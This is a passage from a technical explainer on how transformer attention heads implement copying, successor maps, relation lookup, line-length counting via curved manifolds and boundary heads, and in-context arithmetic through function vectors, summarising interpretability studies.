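Feucht and colleagues tested heads with words such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a series of random tokens followed by the word, then the same random tokens followed by "w". They recorded each head's output just before the second "w", patched it into a prompt whose first half was unrelated, and measured the effect on "ax", the token after "w". A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. If "ax" becomes more likely, the head has probably carried information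 about the whole word. To find ordinary "token induction heads", they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

Few heads ranked near the top on both measures. The token heads tended to attend to the next token to be copied, and the concept heads to the last token of the word, where models usually store the meaning of a word that spans several tokens. Some heads did both. The researchers also measured whether any head raised the probability of the second of two random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the concept heads were not simply copying several tokens in a row.

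Next, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate and ablated the top heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying nonsense. Ablating token heads reduced accuracy on copying nonsense but not on the other tasks. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because it can use either kind of head to do so. Two other models gave similar results, but the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in the fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

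Ablating 32 token heads led models to paraphrase sentences they had been copying word for word. For example, when asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line expression that builds the same list.

A last experiment tested what the concept heads carry. The researchers took the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt asking it to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", which shows that the heads had carried the word's meaning but not its language. Patching function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the meaning of the translated word.

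*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an even more abstract type, "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of variables instead of particular words. The paper distinguishes them from standard induction heads and notes that they closely resemble function-vector heads.

### Successor heads

An OV circuit can also write something different from what it reads. Kamath and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), and it produced "grand" ("large"). A limited set of heads linked features for "small" at the source to features for "large" at the destination. Their attention depended partly on "opposite" features in the query. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model began to predict "petit" and French words with similar meanings.

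The most detailed study of such a transformation is older. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday", "January" to "February" and "3" to "4". To test a head, they took a token's embedding, passed it through the model's first MLP layer, and multiplied the result by the head's OV circuit and the unembedding:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

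Here $W_E\,t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens in a set of numbers, number words, days, months, letters and similar sequences. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test compares a token only with others from its own sequence, so a head could pass on "Monday" even if a word that isn't a day scored higher than "Tuesday".

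A linear map can add one to a month, possibly because the input represents position in a sequence and type of sequence separately. If the vector for "February" is the sum of a "second in its sequence" part and a "month" part, the OV circuit can act on each part and add the results. Suppose the first part adds 4 to the score of everything that is third in a sequence, including "March", "third" and "3", and the second part adds 4 to the score of every month. "March" then scores 8, while "third" and "April" score only 4, and the map doesn't have to multiply the two parts together to produce these scores.

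Gould and colleagues tested for this structure in Pythia-1.4B. They trained one linear map to extract a token's position in its sequence from the output of the first MLP layer, and another to extract the type of sequence. They then combined the position of one token with the type of another. On pairs not used in training, the combination always decoded to the right token.

Combining the position of one token with the type of another also worked for Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. For example, the position of "IV" combined with the type of "Monday" gave "Thursday". The exceptions were "I", "V" and "X", which the model represented as the ninth, twenty-second and twenty-fourth letters of the alphabet. However, the successor head did not always produce the right successor from these combined vectors, so the two maps had not separated position from type perfectly.

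The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to examine the numerical part further. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature, so the researchers identified ten "mod-10" features, one for each remainder after division by 10. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", but also on "February", "second" and "twelve". When they passed this feature alone through the head's OV circuit, the output favoured numbers ending in 3.

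Analyses that did not use the autoencoder also found evidence of these features. A linear probe trained to read the last digit of numerals found similar directions, and it gave the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, such as days and months. Several neurons in the first MLP layer responded most strongly to every tenth number.

### Changing a number by vector arithmetic

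If the mod-10 features carry the number, swapping one for another should change the successor. Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E\,\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The factor $k$ sets the size of the change. As predicted, the head's top output among the ordinal words was now "eighth". When the new remainder was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

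The swaps worked much less well when the new remainder was smaller. Successor heads give higher scores to tokens that come later in a sequence, and the swaps changed the scores too little to overcome this bias. For the numbers 20 to 29, two thirds of such swaps gave a result that was ten too high. The mod-10 features do not have this bias, so the head must also use other numerical information. The swaps also failed for days and letters. The account therefore explains only part of the successor map.

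An attention pattern is not enough to identify a successor head. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each by selecting heads that attend strongly to the current token. In OLMoE, ablating the top five reduced accuracy on sequences by only 2 percentage points, while ablating the model's previous-token heads reduced it by 58. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one. In OLMo 1B, ablating the top five reduced accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads in the same layer reduced it by 58 on average. Because Xu did not check the OV circuits, these results are stronger evidence against the selection method than against the successor map.

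### Reading relations from the weights

A similar calculation can look for other relations in a head's weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, present a method called MAPS that does this without running the model on any text. For every pair of tokens $s$ and $t$, they compute

$$M_{s,t} = u_t^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, e_s$$

A high value means that the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. A head counts as implementing the country-to-capital relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the capital is among the highest-scoring tokens in the country's row, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1 models. This threshold is low, since a "country-to-capital head" can fail on up to 85% of countries.

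Elhelo and Geva applied the method to 20 relations in six models and checked the results against each head's output on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated strongly with the scores from the outputs for most relations (0.85 for country to capital). The correlation was weaker for some relations, such as a word and its last letter. For that relation, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt. In such cases, the head's output depends on the context as well as on the map in its weights.

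They also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 in Pythia 12B, and tested the model on questions that require it. For comparison, they removed equally many random heads. They also tested the model on other relations with the high-scoring heads removed. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Relation | All heads | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after removing relation heads |
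|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 → 90 |
| Country to language | 100 | 8 | 96 | 89 → 89 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83 → 79 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91 → 74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 → 63 |

The heads for capitals and languages were important for their own relation but hardly mattered for the others. The heads for comparatives were less specific. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models. The experiment supports the method for groups of heads but does not show how much any single head contributed.

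MAPS can also start from a head instead of a relation. It selects the 30 tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most, lists the five highest-scoring outputs for each, and prompts GPT-4o to describe any pattern. Elhelo and Geva did this for all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of them, ranging from 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers and from 20 to 60% in the first and last layers. One head mapped units of time to longer ones: day to month, month to year and year to decade. Others completed word fragments or capitalised words.

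In 80% of the cases that human judges checked, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. The 62% figure measures how many heads have some recognisable pattern among their strongest mappings, and the rest of a head's behaviour may look different. The method also leaves out the QK circuit, so it cannot show when a head will use its map. It can find only relations between single tokens in the vocabulary, which may be why it covers the early layers poorly. However, when Elhelo and Geva tested countries and other items that span several tokens, the scores from the weights predicted the heads' outputs about as well as before in most cases.

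### From tokens to directions

Later work has looked for maps between directions in the residual stream as well as between tokens. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the OV circuits of 80 concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the resulting matrix to the model's internal vectors for words. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with the transformed vectors, compared with 47% with the original ones.

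Summing the OV circuits of token induction heads worked better for spelling and word endings, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. An OV circuit can therefore copy one kind of information about a word and drop the rest, and these two groups of heads keep different kinds. Performance held up when the researchers kept only the strongest 256 of the 4,096 directions in the combined matrices.

Other researchers break up the matrix of a single head with singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

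$$W_O W_V = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

Each part reads along one direction, $b_i$, and writes along another, $a_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this decomposition to interpret heads in CLIP, a model that links images and text, without running the model on any data. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies the decomposition to the QK circuit too. In its account, information passes between two tokens when they match a pair of strong directions in the QK circuit and the source token matches a strong read direction in the OV circuit.

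Such directions always exist mathematically, but they may not mean anything. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses theory and experiments, including a toy model, to show that under some conditions they align with the features a head uses. In the toy model, the features and directions come into alignment during training.

Even when the directions are meaningful, a single part may be too small a unit. An OV circuit with only one part always writes along the same direction, so it could not copy "Jordan" in one text and "Jackson" in another. Luger and colleagues point out that methods built on such parts split copying and succession into many features, although each may be better understood as one behaviour. A head can also be too small a unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all the weights of a small language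 model with 67 million parameters, and the resulting parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

### Computations without a linguistic name

A matching rule in the QK circuit and a linear map in the OV circuit together define a computation. Some of these computations have familiar names, such as "country to capital". Others combine things that grammar and semantics separate. The successor head, for example, uses one feature for "February", "twelve" and "32".

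Kamath and colleagues found another example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and "discordance heads" did so when they didn't. The OV circuits of the concordance heads turned features of the banana into a feature for plausible properties, and those of the discordance heads turned them into a feature for discordant statements. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

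To test this account, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads responded to sums. When the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attended from "23" to "5". The query contained a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which matched the "5" in the question. When the question had a 6 instead of the 5, the discordance heads attended more strongly. These heads all check whether two pieces of information fit together, so "colour head" and "addition head" would both be poor names for them.

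## Heads that compare two lengths to decide where a line ends

Heads can also compare quantities. In the most detailed study of this, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text.

Source code, old emails, court rulings and many other texts in a model's training data have a maximum line length. To continue such a text, the model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only a list of tokens, with no record of how many characters each one contains, so it has to work out how long the current line is, how long lines in the document can be, and how long the next word is.

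The researchers' main example has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed from 13 to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

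To test the model systematically, the researchers removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and put new ones in at a fixed width, always between words. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### The character count as a curve

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token itself. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. However, the researchers found that the model does not store the count along a single direction, with higher counts further out.

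They averaged the residual-stream vectors at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and in those directions the averages formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix. This curve is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, here the count, specifies a point on it even though it bends through several dimensions. The probe could still succeed, just as you can tell the number of a step on a spiral staircase from its height even though the staircase keeps turning.

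The same curve can also be described with ten sparse features, each responding to a different range of the count, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active, and mixing them in different proportions traced out the curve between them. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is at a particular location. The count is only approximate. Probes trained to pick out the exact count after layer 1 were typically off by about 5 characters.

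Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers set its directions to zero in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline, but not otherwise. In the second, they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to some other number $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens with count $c$. They made this substitution in three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens of the prompt, keeping the earlier token's count 6 lower so that the two counts stayed consistent. The substitution changed whether the model broke the line, even when it was limited to the six directions of the curve.

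Because both averages are points on the curve, the substitution moves the activation from one meaningful count to another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that interventions along a curve change a model's behaviour smoothly. It attributes many failures of straight-line interventions to the assumption that the space is flat.

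### Why the curve has ripples

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the count vectors, it is high between neighbouring counts, negative between counts further apart, and positive again beyond that. The researchers call this pattern "ringing".

The rippling comes from fitting many values into few dimensions. With 150 dimensions, the vector for each count could be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. If the counts are arranged in a circle, the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the largest terms of the Fourier series, the sum of waves that describes how similarity changes with distance. Dropping the smaller terms leaves ripples. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest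 neighbours on either side and repelled the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

Similar curves occur for years and other ordered concepts. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues prove that the curves in simple word-embedding models come from word statistics. If how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between the concepts they name, as it roughly does for months and years, the coordinates of their vectors are sine waves. The shape remained even after the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They cite the line-breaking study as a motivation, but their proof does not directly cover it, because the model has to compute a character count and cannot look it up as it would a word's meaning.

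### Building the count from token lengths

The token embeddings contain information about each token's length. To count the characters in a line, the model has to add up the lengths of all its tokens. This is awkward for an attention head, which computes a weighted average, because three 4-character tokens have the same average length as ten such tokens.

The last newline solves the problem by serving as an anchor. Gurnee and colleagues show how with an idealised head that gives the newline all its attention at the start of a line. Each new token then takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention away from the newline. If the newline contributes nothing to the output, and each token contributes a vector $v$ multiplied by its length $\ell_s$, the output is

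$$\alpha \sum_s \ell_s\, v$$

where the sum runs over the tokens since the newline. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the newline keeps a weight of 0.85 and the output is $0.65v$, or 0.05 times the 13 characters so far. Another token of 5 characters raises the output to $0.9v$. The head runs out of attention after 20 tokens.

The real heads in layer 0 use a rougher method. Each one attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The head L0H1 makes three kinds of contribution to the count:

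- For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends to the newline. Its output then favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80.
- Later it spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. When none is left on the newline, the head's default estimate is 40 characters, which is about eight tokens of five characters each.
- It corrects this estimate for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. Tokens shorter than 4 characters shift the output towards counts of 10 to 35, and tokens of 5 or more characters shift it the other way.

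When the head divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output is a mixture of these estimates. The OV circuit can be a fixed linear map because the attention pattern determines which estimate the circuit writes.

L0H1's output does not distinguish a line of 60 characters from one of 100, because the head no longer attends to the newline at either length. Other heads stop attending to the newline at different lengths, so together they track the count over a longer line. Each layer-0 head's output lies almost on a straight ray, and only the sum of several outputs forms a curve. Five layer-0 heads together predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Layer-1 heads repeat the operation with layer 0's estimate as an extra input, and eleven heads from the two layers reached 0.97.

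The count is spread over several heads, so studying any one of them would not reveal it. Researchers call this attention superposition. The account leaves out the MLP layers because the attention heads affected the representation of the count four times as much.

### Rotating one curve to match another

The model also needs the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the newline tokens in a separate family of features that respond to the number of characters between consecutive newlines. Luger and colleagues report that one of the heads that compute this width also has unrelated behaviours and uses output from character-counting heads in the previous layer.

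"Boundary heads" compare the current count with the line width, which are at different positions in the text. The current token supplies the query, which contains the count $i$, and an earlier newline supplies the key, which contains the line width $k$. A boundary head attends strongly to the newline when $i$ is slightly less than $k$.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rule in the weights. They trained probes for every count and every line width, which gave them one direction per value. In the residual stream, each count's direction was most similar to the direction for the same line width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. When they multiplied the count directions by a boundary head's query matrix and the width directions by its key matrix, the highest similarities rose to almost 1, and each count now matched a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer produced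 almost no pattern.

A simplified version shows how a rotation can compare two numbers. Put the counts on a circle, 2.4 degrees apart, so that 150 characters make one full turn. Count $i$ is the point $(\cos 2.4^\circ i,\ \sin 2.4^\circ i)$, and line width $k$ is the corresponding point at $2.4^\circ k$. Suppose the query matrix rotates every count forward by 12 degrees, or 5 characters, and the key matrix leaves the widths where they are. The score is the dot product of the two points:

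$$\cos 2.4^\circ(i+5)\,\cos 2.4^\circ k + \sin 2.4^\circ(i+5)\,\sin 2.4^\circ k = \cos\!\big(2.4^\circ(i+5-k)\big)$$

The left side contains only products of a query entry and a key entry, so a dot product can compute it. The right side depends only on the difference between the count and the width. If the width is 50, the score is highest at $i = 45$. If the width is 80, the same two matrices give the highest score at $i = 75$, so the head does not need a separate rule for each width.

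On a single circle, the peak is very broad. Adding two more circles, on which the counts move two and three times as fast, sharpens it. Each circle takes two dimensions, so this version has six, like the real curve. The head rotates the three circles by 12, 24 and 36 degrees, and the score is the average of the three cosines. The table compares both versions with a one-dimensional code, in which the count and the width are each a single number and the score is their product.

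| Count $i$ (width 50) | One circle | Three circles | One-dimensional code, $i \times 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 1,000 |
| 35 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1,750 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2,500 |
| 55 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 2,750 |
| 70 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 3,500 |

The product of the count and the width keeps growing past the end of the line, so it doesn't mark the boundary. Adding a constant to either number doesn't help, because for any given width the score is still a straight-line function of the count, which has no peak in the middle.

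Softmax sharpens the peak further. Suppose the head multiplies the three-circle score by 20, and all the other tokens together have the same effect as one token with a score of 18. The newline's weight is then 0.88 at a count of 45, 0.50 at 40 and 50, and less than 0.01 at 35 and 55. Softmax also suppresses the ripples, because a score far below the maximum gets almost no weight.

Unlike in the simplified version, the model's curve is not a set of perfect circles, and higher counts are more closely spaced. But circles are a good approximation. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components, which correspond to circles of this kind, explained at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of PCA directions, which explain as much variance as possible. The approximation matters because a head's matrices can apply only linear maps, which can slide a curve made of circles along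 itself but cannot do this with most other curves that bend as much.

### Why the count needs several dimensions

Besides allowing a peak in the score, a multidimensional code makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. If 150 counts lay along a ray, spaced far enough apart to distinguish, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Such a range of lengths is a problem for a transformer, and layer normalisation would remove much of the difference. On a curve, the vectors can all have similar lengths and still be well separated. In the simplified version, neighbouring counts are about 2.2 times as far apart on three circles as on one, for vectors of the same total length.

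Separation seems to matter for other kinds of counting too. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with around 30 billion parameters that counted well when the count was low but made errors as it grew. A linear method could still recover the right count from the activations when the answer was wrong, but the average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts.

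### Why one boundary head is not enough

When a boundary head attends to a newline, its OV circuit writes in nearly the same direction every time, and the attention weight determines how much it writes, so the output is close to a single number. In the simplified version, that number is the same at a count of 40, with ten characters left, as at a count of 50, with none left.

A second head with a different offset removes the ambiguity. If it rotates the counts by 15 characters instead of 5, its attention peaks at a count of 35. It then gives the newline a weight of 0.50 at a count of 40 and almost none at 50.

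Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this arrangement. The researchers examined three boundary heads in one layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output was similar with 5 and 17 characters left, so it could not tell them apart by itself. Its output changed most between 0 and 10 characters left and between 15 and 20. The second head's output changed most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traced a two-dimensional curve on which the counts of remaining characters were evenly spaced. Several layers contain such sets, usually of about three heads.

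Gurnee and colleagues had predicted the additional heads after finding the first one, reasoning that a single head could not produce enough curvature in the output. A role name such as "newline head" would not have led to this prediction, because it leaves out how the head's output varies with the number of characters left.

The researchers repeated both interventions on the characters-remaining curve. Removing its two main directions again mostly affected newline predictions, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

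### How features led to the curves

The researchers first studied the behaviour with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They did not know to separate line width from character count, and did not expect the width to be stored only at newlines. QK attribution gave them a better starting point. On the "aluminum" prompt, the strongest pair of features was a query feature for a current character count of 35 to 50 and a key feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

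A list of such pairs could describe the whole comparison, but it would be long, and the rotation covers them all with one rule. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding a model through many small features a "complexity tax", which a geometric description can reduce. They also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, so these features were not an accident of one training run.

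### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary heads' output does not depend on the next word. About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular directions, so adding the two vectors keeps both numbers available.

In a simplified picture, the number of characters left on the line is the horizontal coordinate and the length of the next token is the vertical one. The diagonal where they are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't. The "aluminum" example, with 8 characters left and 10 needed, falls on the side where the line should break. The model can make this decision with a single linear threshold.

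The researchers found such a boundary from average activations. On real text, it predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a newline gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

The same combination appeared in the model's features. The feature that most influenced the newline prediction in the "aluminum" prompt raised the probability of a newline and lowered that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" as the next word and one that represents the approaching line boundary. Other features suppressed the newline when the next word would only just fit.

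This part of the account is less complete than the part about comparing lengths. It treats the next word as a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues say there must be another mechanism for words that span several. At the end of a line, the model's predictions for the next token were also quite different from those on the same text without newlines, so the model does not simply shift the probability of every word that won't fit onto the newline.

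### Misleading the count

If the count depends on attention to the last newline, drawing that attention away should cause errors. The researchers examined the important heads on a wider range of text. In records of code changes, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to "@@", which marks a place where it can make sense to start counting.

When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, the same heads divided their attention between the newline and the "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. The researchers call this a "visual illusion", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

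To check whether any odd insertion would disrupt the prediction, the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters. Without an insertion, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered it only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these were related to code or used as separators, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the usual targets tended to disrupt the prediction more.

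The illusion also occurred when the model had to identify the shorter of two lines. Adding "@@" to a line made the model underestimate its length, unless the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, as expected if the count partly restarts at "@@". The experiment is a good test of the account because the account predicted an error on unusual text, although the choice of "@@" came from observing the heads and not from the geometry alone.

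### What the account leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest line so far or an average that favours recent ones. These two methods would give different predictions in a document whose line width changes, but the researchers did not examine such documents. Nor did they examine how the model handles uncertainty in its own count.

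The interventions are strong evidence that the model uses the count and the number of characters left. Because they changed whole sets of directions in the residual stream, they do not measure how much any one head contributes.

Line breaking was also a favourable case to study, because the model does it well and the researchers knew which quantities it needed and could calculate their true values for any text. This let them average the activations for each count and see the curve directly. For a concept with no obvious scale, nobody would know which activations to average, and the researchers say that finding such structures automatically is still an open problem.

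### Similar curves and heads in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. How well a model predicted the newlines depended on more than its size. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of them right, while a Pythia model about a quarter of its size, with 410 million parameters, got 63.8%. The best Gemma 2 model got 78.1%. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data explains much of the difference.

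The stronger models also had a curve for the character count. In Llama-3.1 8B, the average vectors moved steadily around a circle in the first two PCA directions, completing one turn about every 155 characters. Three directions captured at least 94% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, so these curves took up fewer dimensions than the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The count was also easiest to read in later layers, from layer 3 to layer 18 depending on the model. The replication supports the claim that the curve exists, but it did not include interventions on the curve or a search for boundary heads. It also used only one line width, so it cannot show how the curve relates to other widths.

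The closest match for the boundary heads comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). Two of the three researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication, but the model and tasks are different. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope".

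The researchers patched activations from a prompt with a shorter target length into the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt. This made the model much more likely to write the final word early, but only if they patched between about layer 4 and layer 18. Patching a later layer had no such effect, presumably because heads in layer 18 had already read the length. Only three heads in that layer, L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30, wrote a noticeable amount of information from this token. One was most active early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards, and one just before the end. Their combined output was largest right before the target length.

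These "countdown heads" also worked when the prompt did not state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model several random strings of equal length, each enclosed in a pair of punctuation marks. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model predicted that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length. Closing marks therefore store the length of the preceding string, as newlines do in the line-breaking study.

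The geometry was similar too. The heads' keys formed a curve ordered by target length, and their queries formed a curve ordered by current position. In two of the three heads, the query for each position was most similar to the key for the equal target length, while the third head's peak was shifted towards longer targets. The similarities also showed ringing. All three heads share the same key and value matrices, so the differences in where they peak must come from their queries. The evidence for this geometry comes from comparing the vectors without changing them.

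To find other uses, the researchers turned the heads' outputs into probes for the last words of a sentence and ran them on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chats. They then selected examples by hand from the passages with high scores. The probes responded near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, table cells and SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. They also responded in haikus, where the number of syllables limits each line. Because the examples were picked by hand, they don't show how often the heads do this or what else they do. But they suggest that "sentence-length head" would be too narrow a name for a head that compares a position with a target, whatever the text.

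## Heads that gather a number from examples

Boundary heads and countdown heads compare quantities that the model has read or counted, while other heads collect a number that the text never states. In the prompt "3→20#41→58#…#25→", the model must infer from the examples that the rule is "add 17" and apply it to 25. Most research on how heads pass on such a rule starts from function vectors.

### Function vectors

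A function vector is a sum of average head outputs that makes a model perform a task without any examples of it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lists of word pairs that demonstrated a task, such as words with their opposites or countries with their capitals. They recorded each head's average output at the last token over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The ten heads with the largest average rise across tasks make up a set $\mathcal{H}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is

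$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average output of head $h$ on that task.

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model, counting only words that the model got right with ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 67.7% of the time, up from 0.3%.

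Because the vector is an average over many words, it can't contain the antonym of any particular one. Later layers have to find it, which may be why adding the vector near the end of the model had much less effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found further evidence for this, using vectors from the residual stream instead of from selected heads. With some of them, the model gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, yet when Nadaf converted these vectors into vocabulary scores, the top tokens formed no coherent set.

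### From 1,024 heads to three

Antonym prompts and capital-city prompts contain different kinds of words, so their function vectors can differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, avoided this problem by using tasks that differ only in one number, $k$. They asked Llama-3-8B-instruct to infer "add $k$" for every $k$ from 1 to 30, with inputs from 1 to 100. With five examples, the model got 87% of the answers right. They looked for function-vector heads because *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) had found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on these heads and less on induction heads.

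For each $k$, Hu and colleagues averaged every head's output at the last token over 100 prompts. They gave each of the 1,024 heads a weight $c_h$ between 0 and 1 and added the weighted sum of the averages to a prompt without examples, such as "25→". An optimiser then adjusted all the weights together to minimise

$$\text{average of } -\log p(x+k) \; + \; \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

The first term is small when the model gives the right answer, $x+k$, a high probability. The second term grows with every head that contributes, so a head keeps a substantial weight only if its output helps enough. The search used 25 of the 30 values of $k$, but the weights worked about as well on the other five, with 87% accuracy compared with 92% for prompts with examples.

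Thirty-three heads ended up with weights above 0.2, and the rest had weights below 0.01. Simply adding up the outputs of the 33 heads gave 85% accuracy. The 33 heads that scored highest on Todd and colleagues' measure, which tests one head at a time, reached only 31%.

Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the 33 heads convey only the kind of answer to give, such as a number. To remove the information about $k$ but keep everything else, they replaced a head's average output for one $k$ with its average over all 30 values of $k$. They could do this to every head except L15H2, L15H1 and L13H6 and still get 79% accuracy. Format seems to matter in other arithmetic prompts too. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that a consistent format guided four models more strongly than whether the examples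 were correct.

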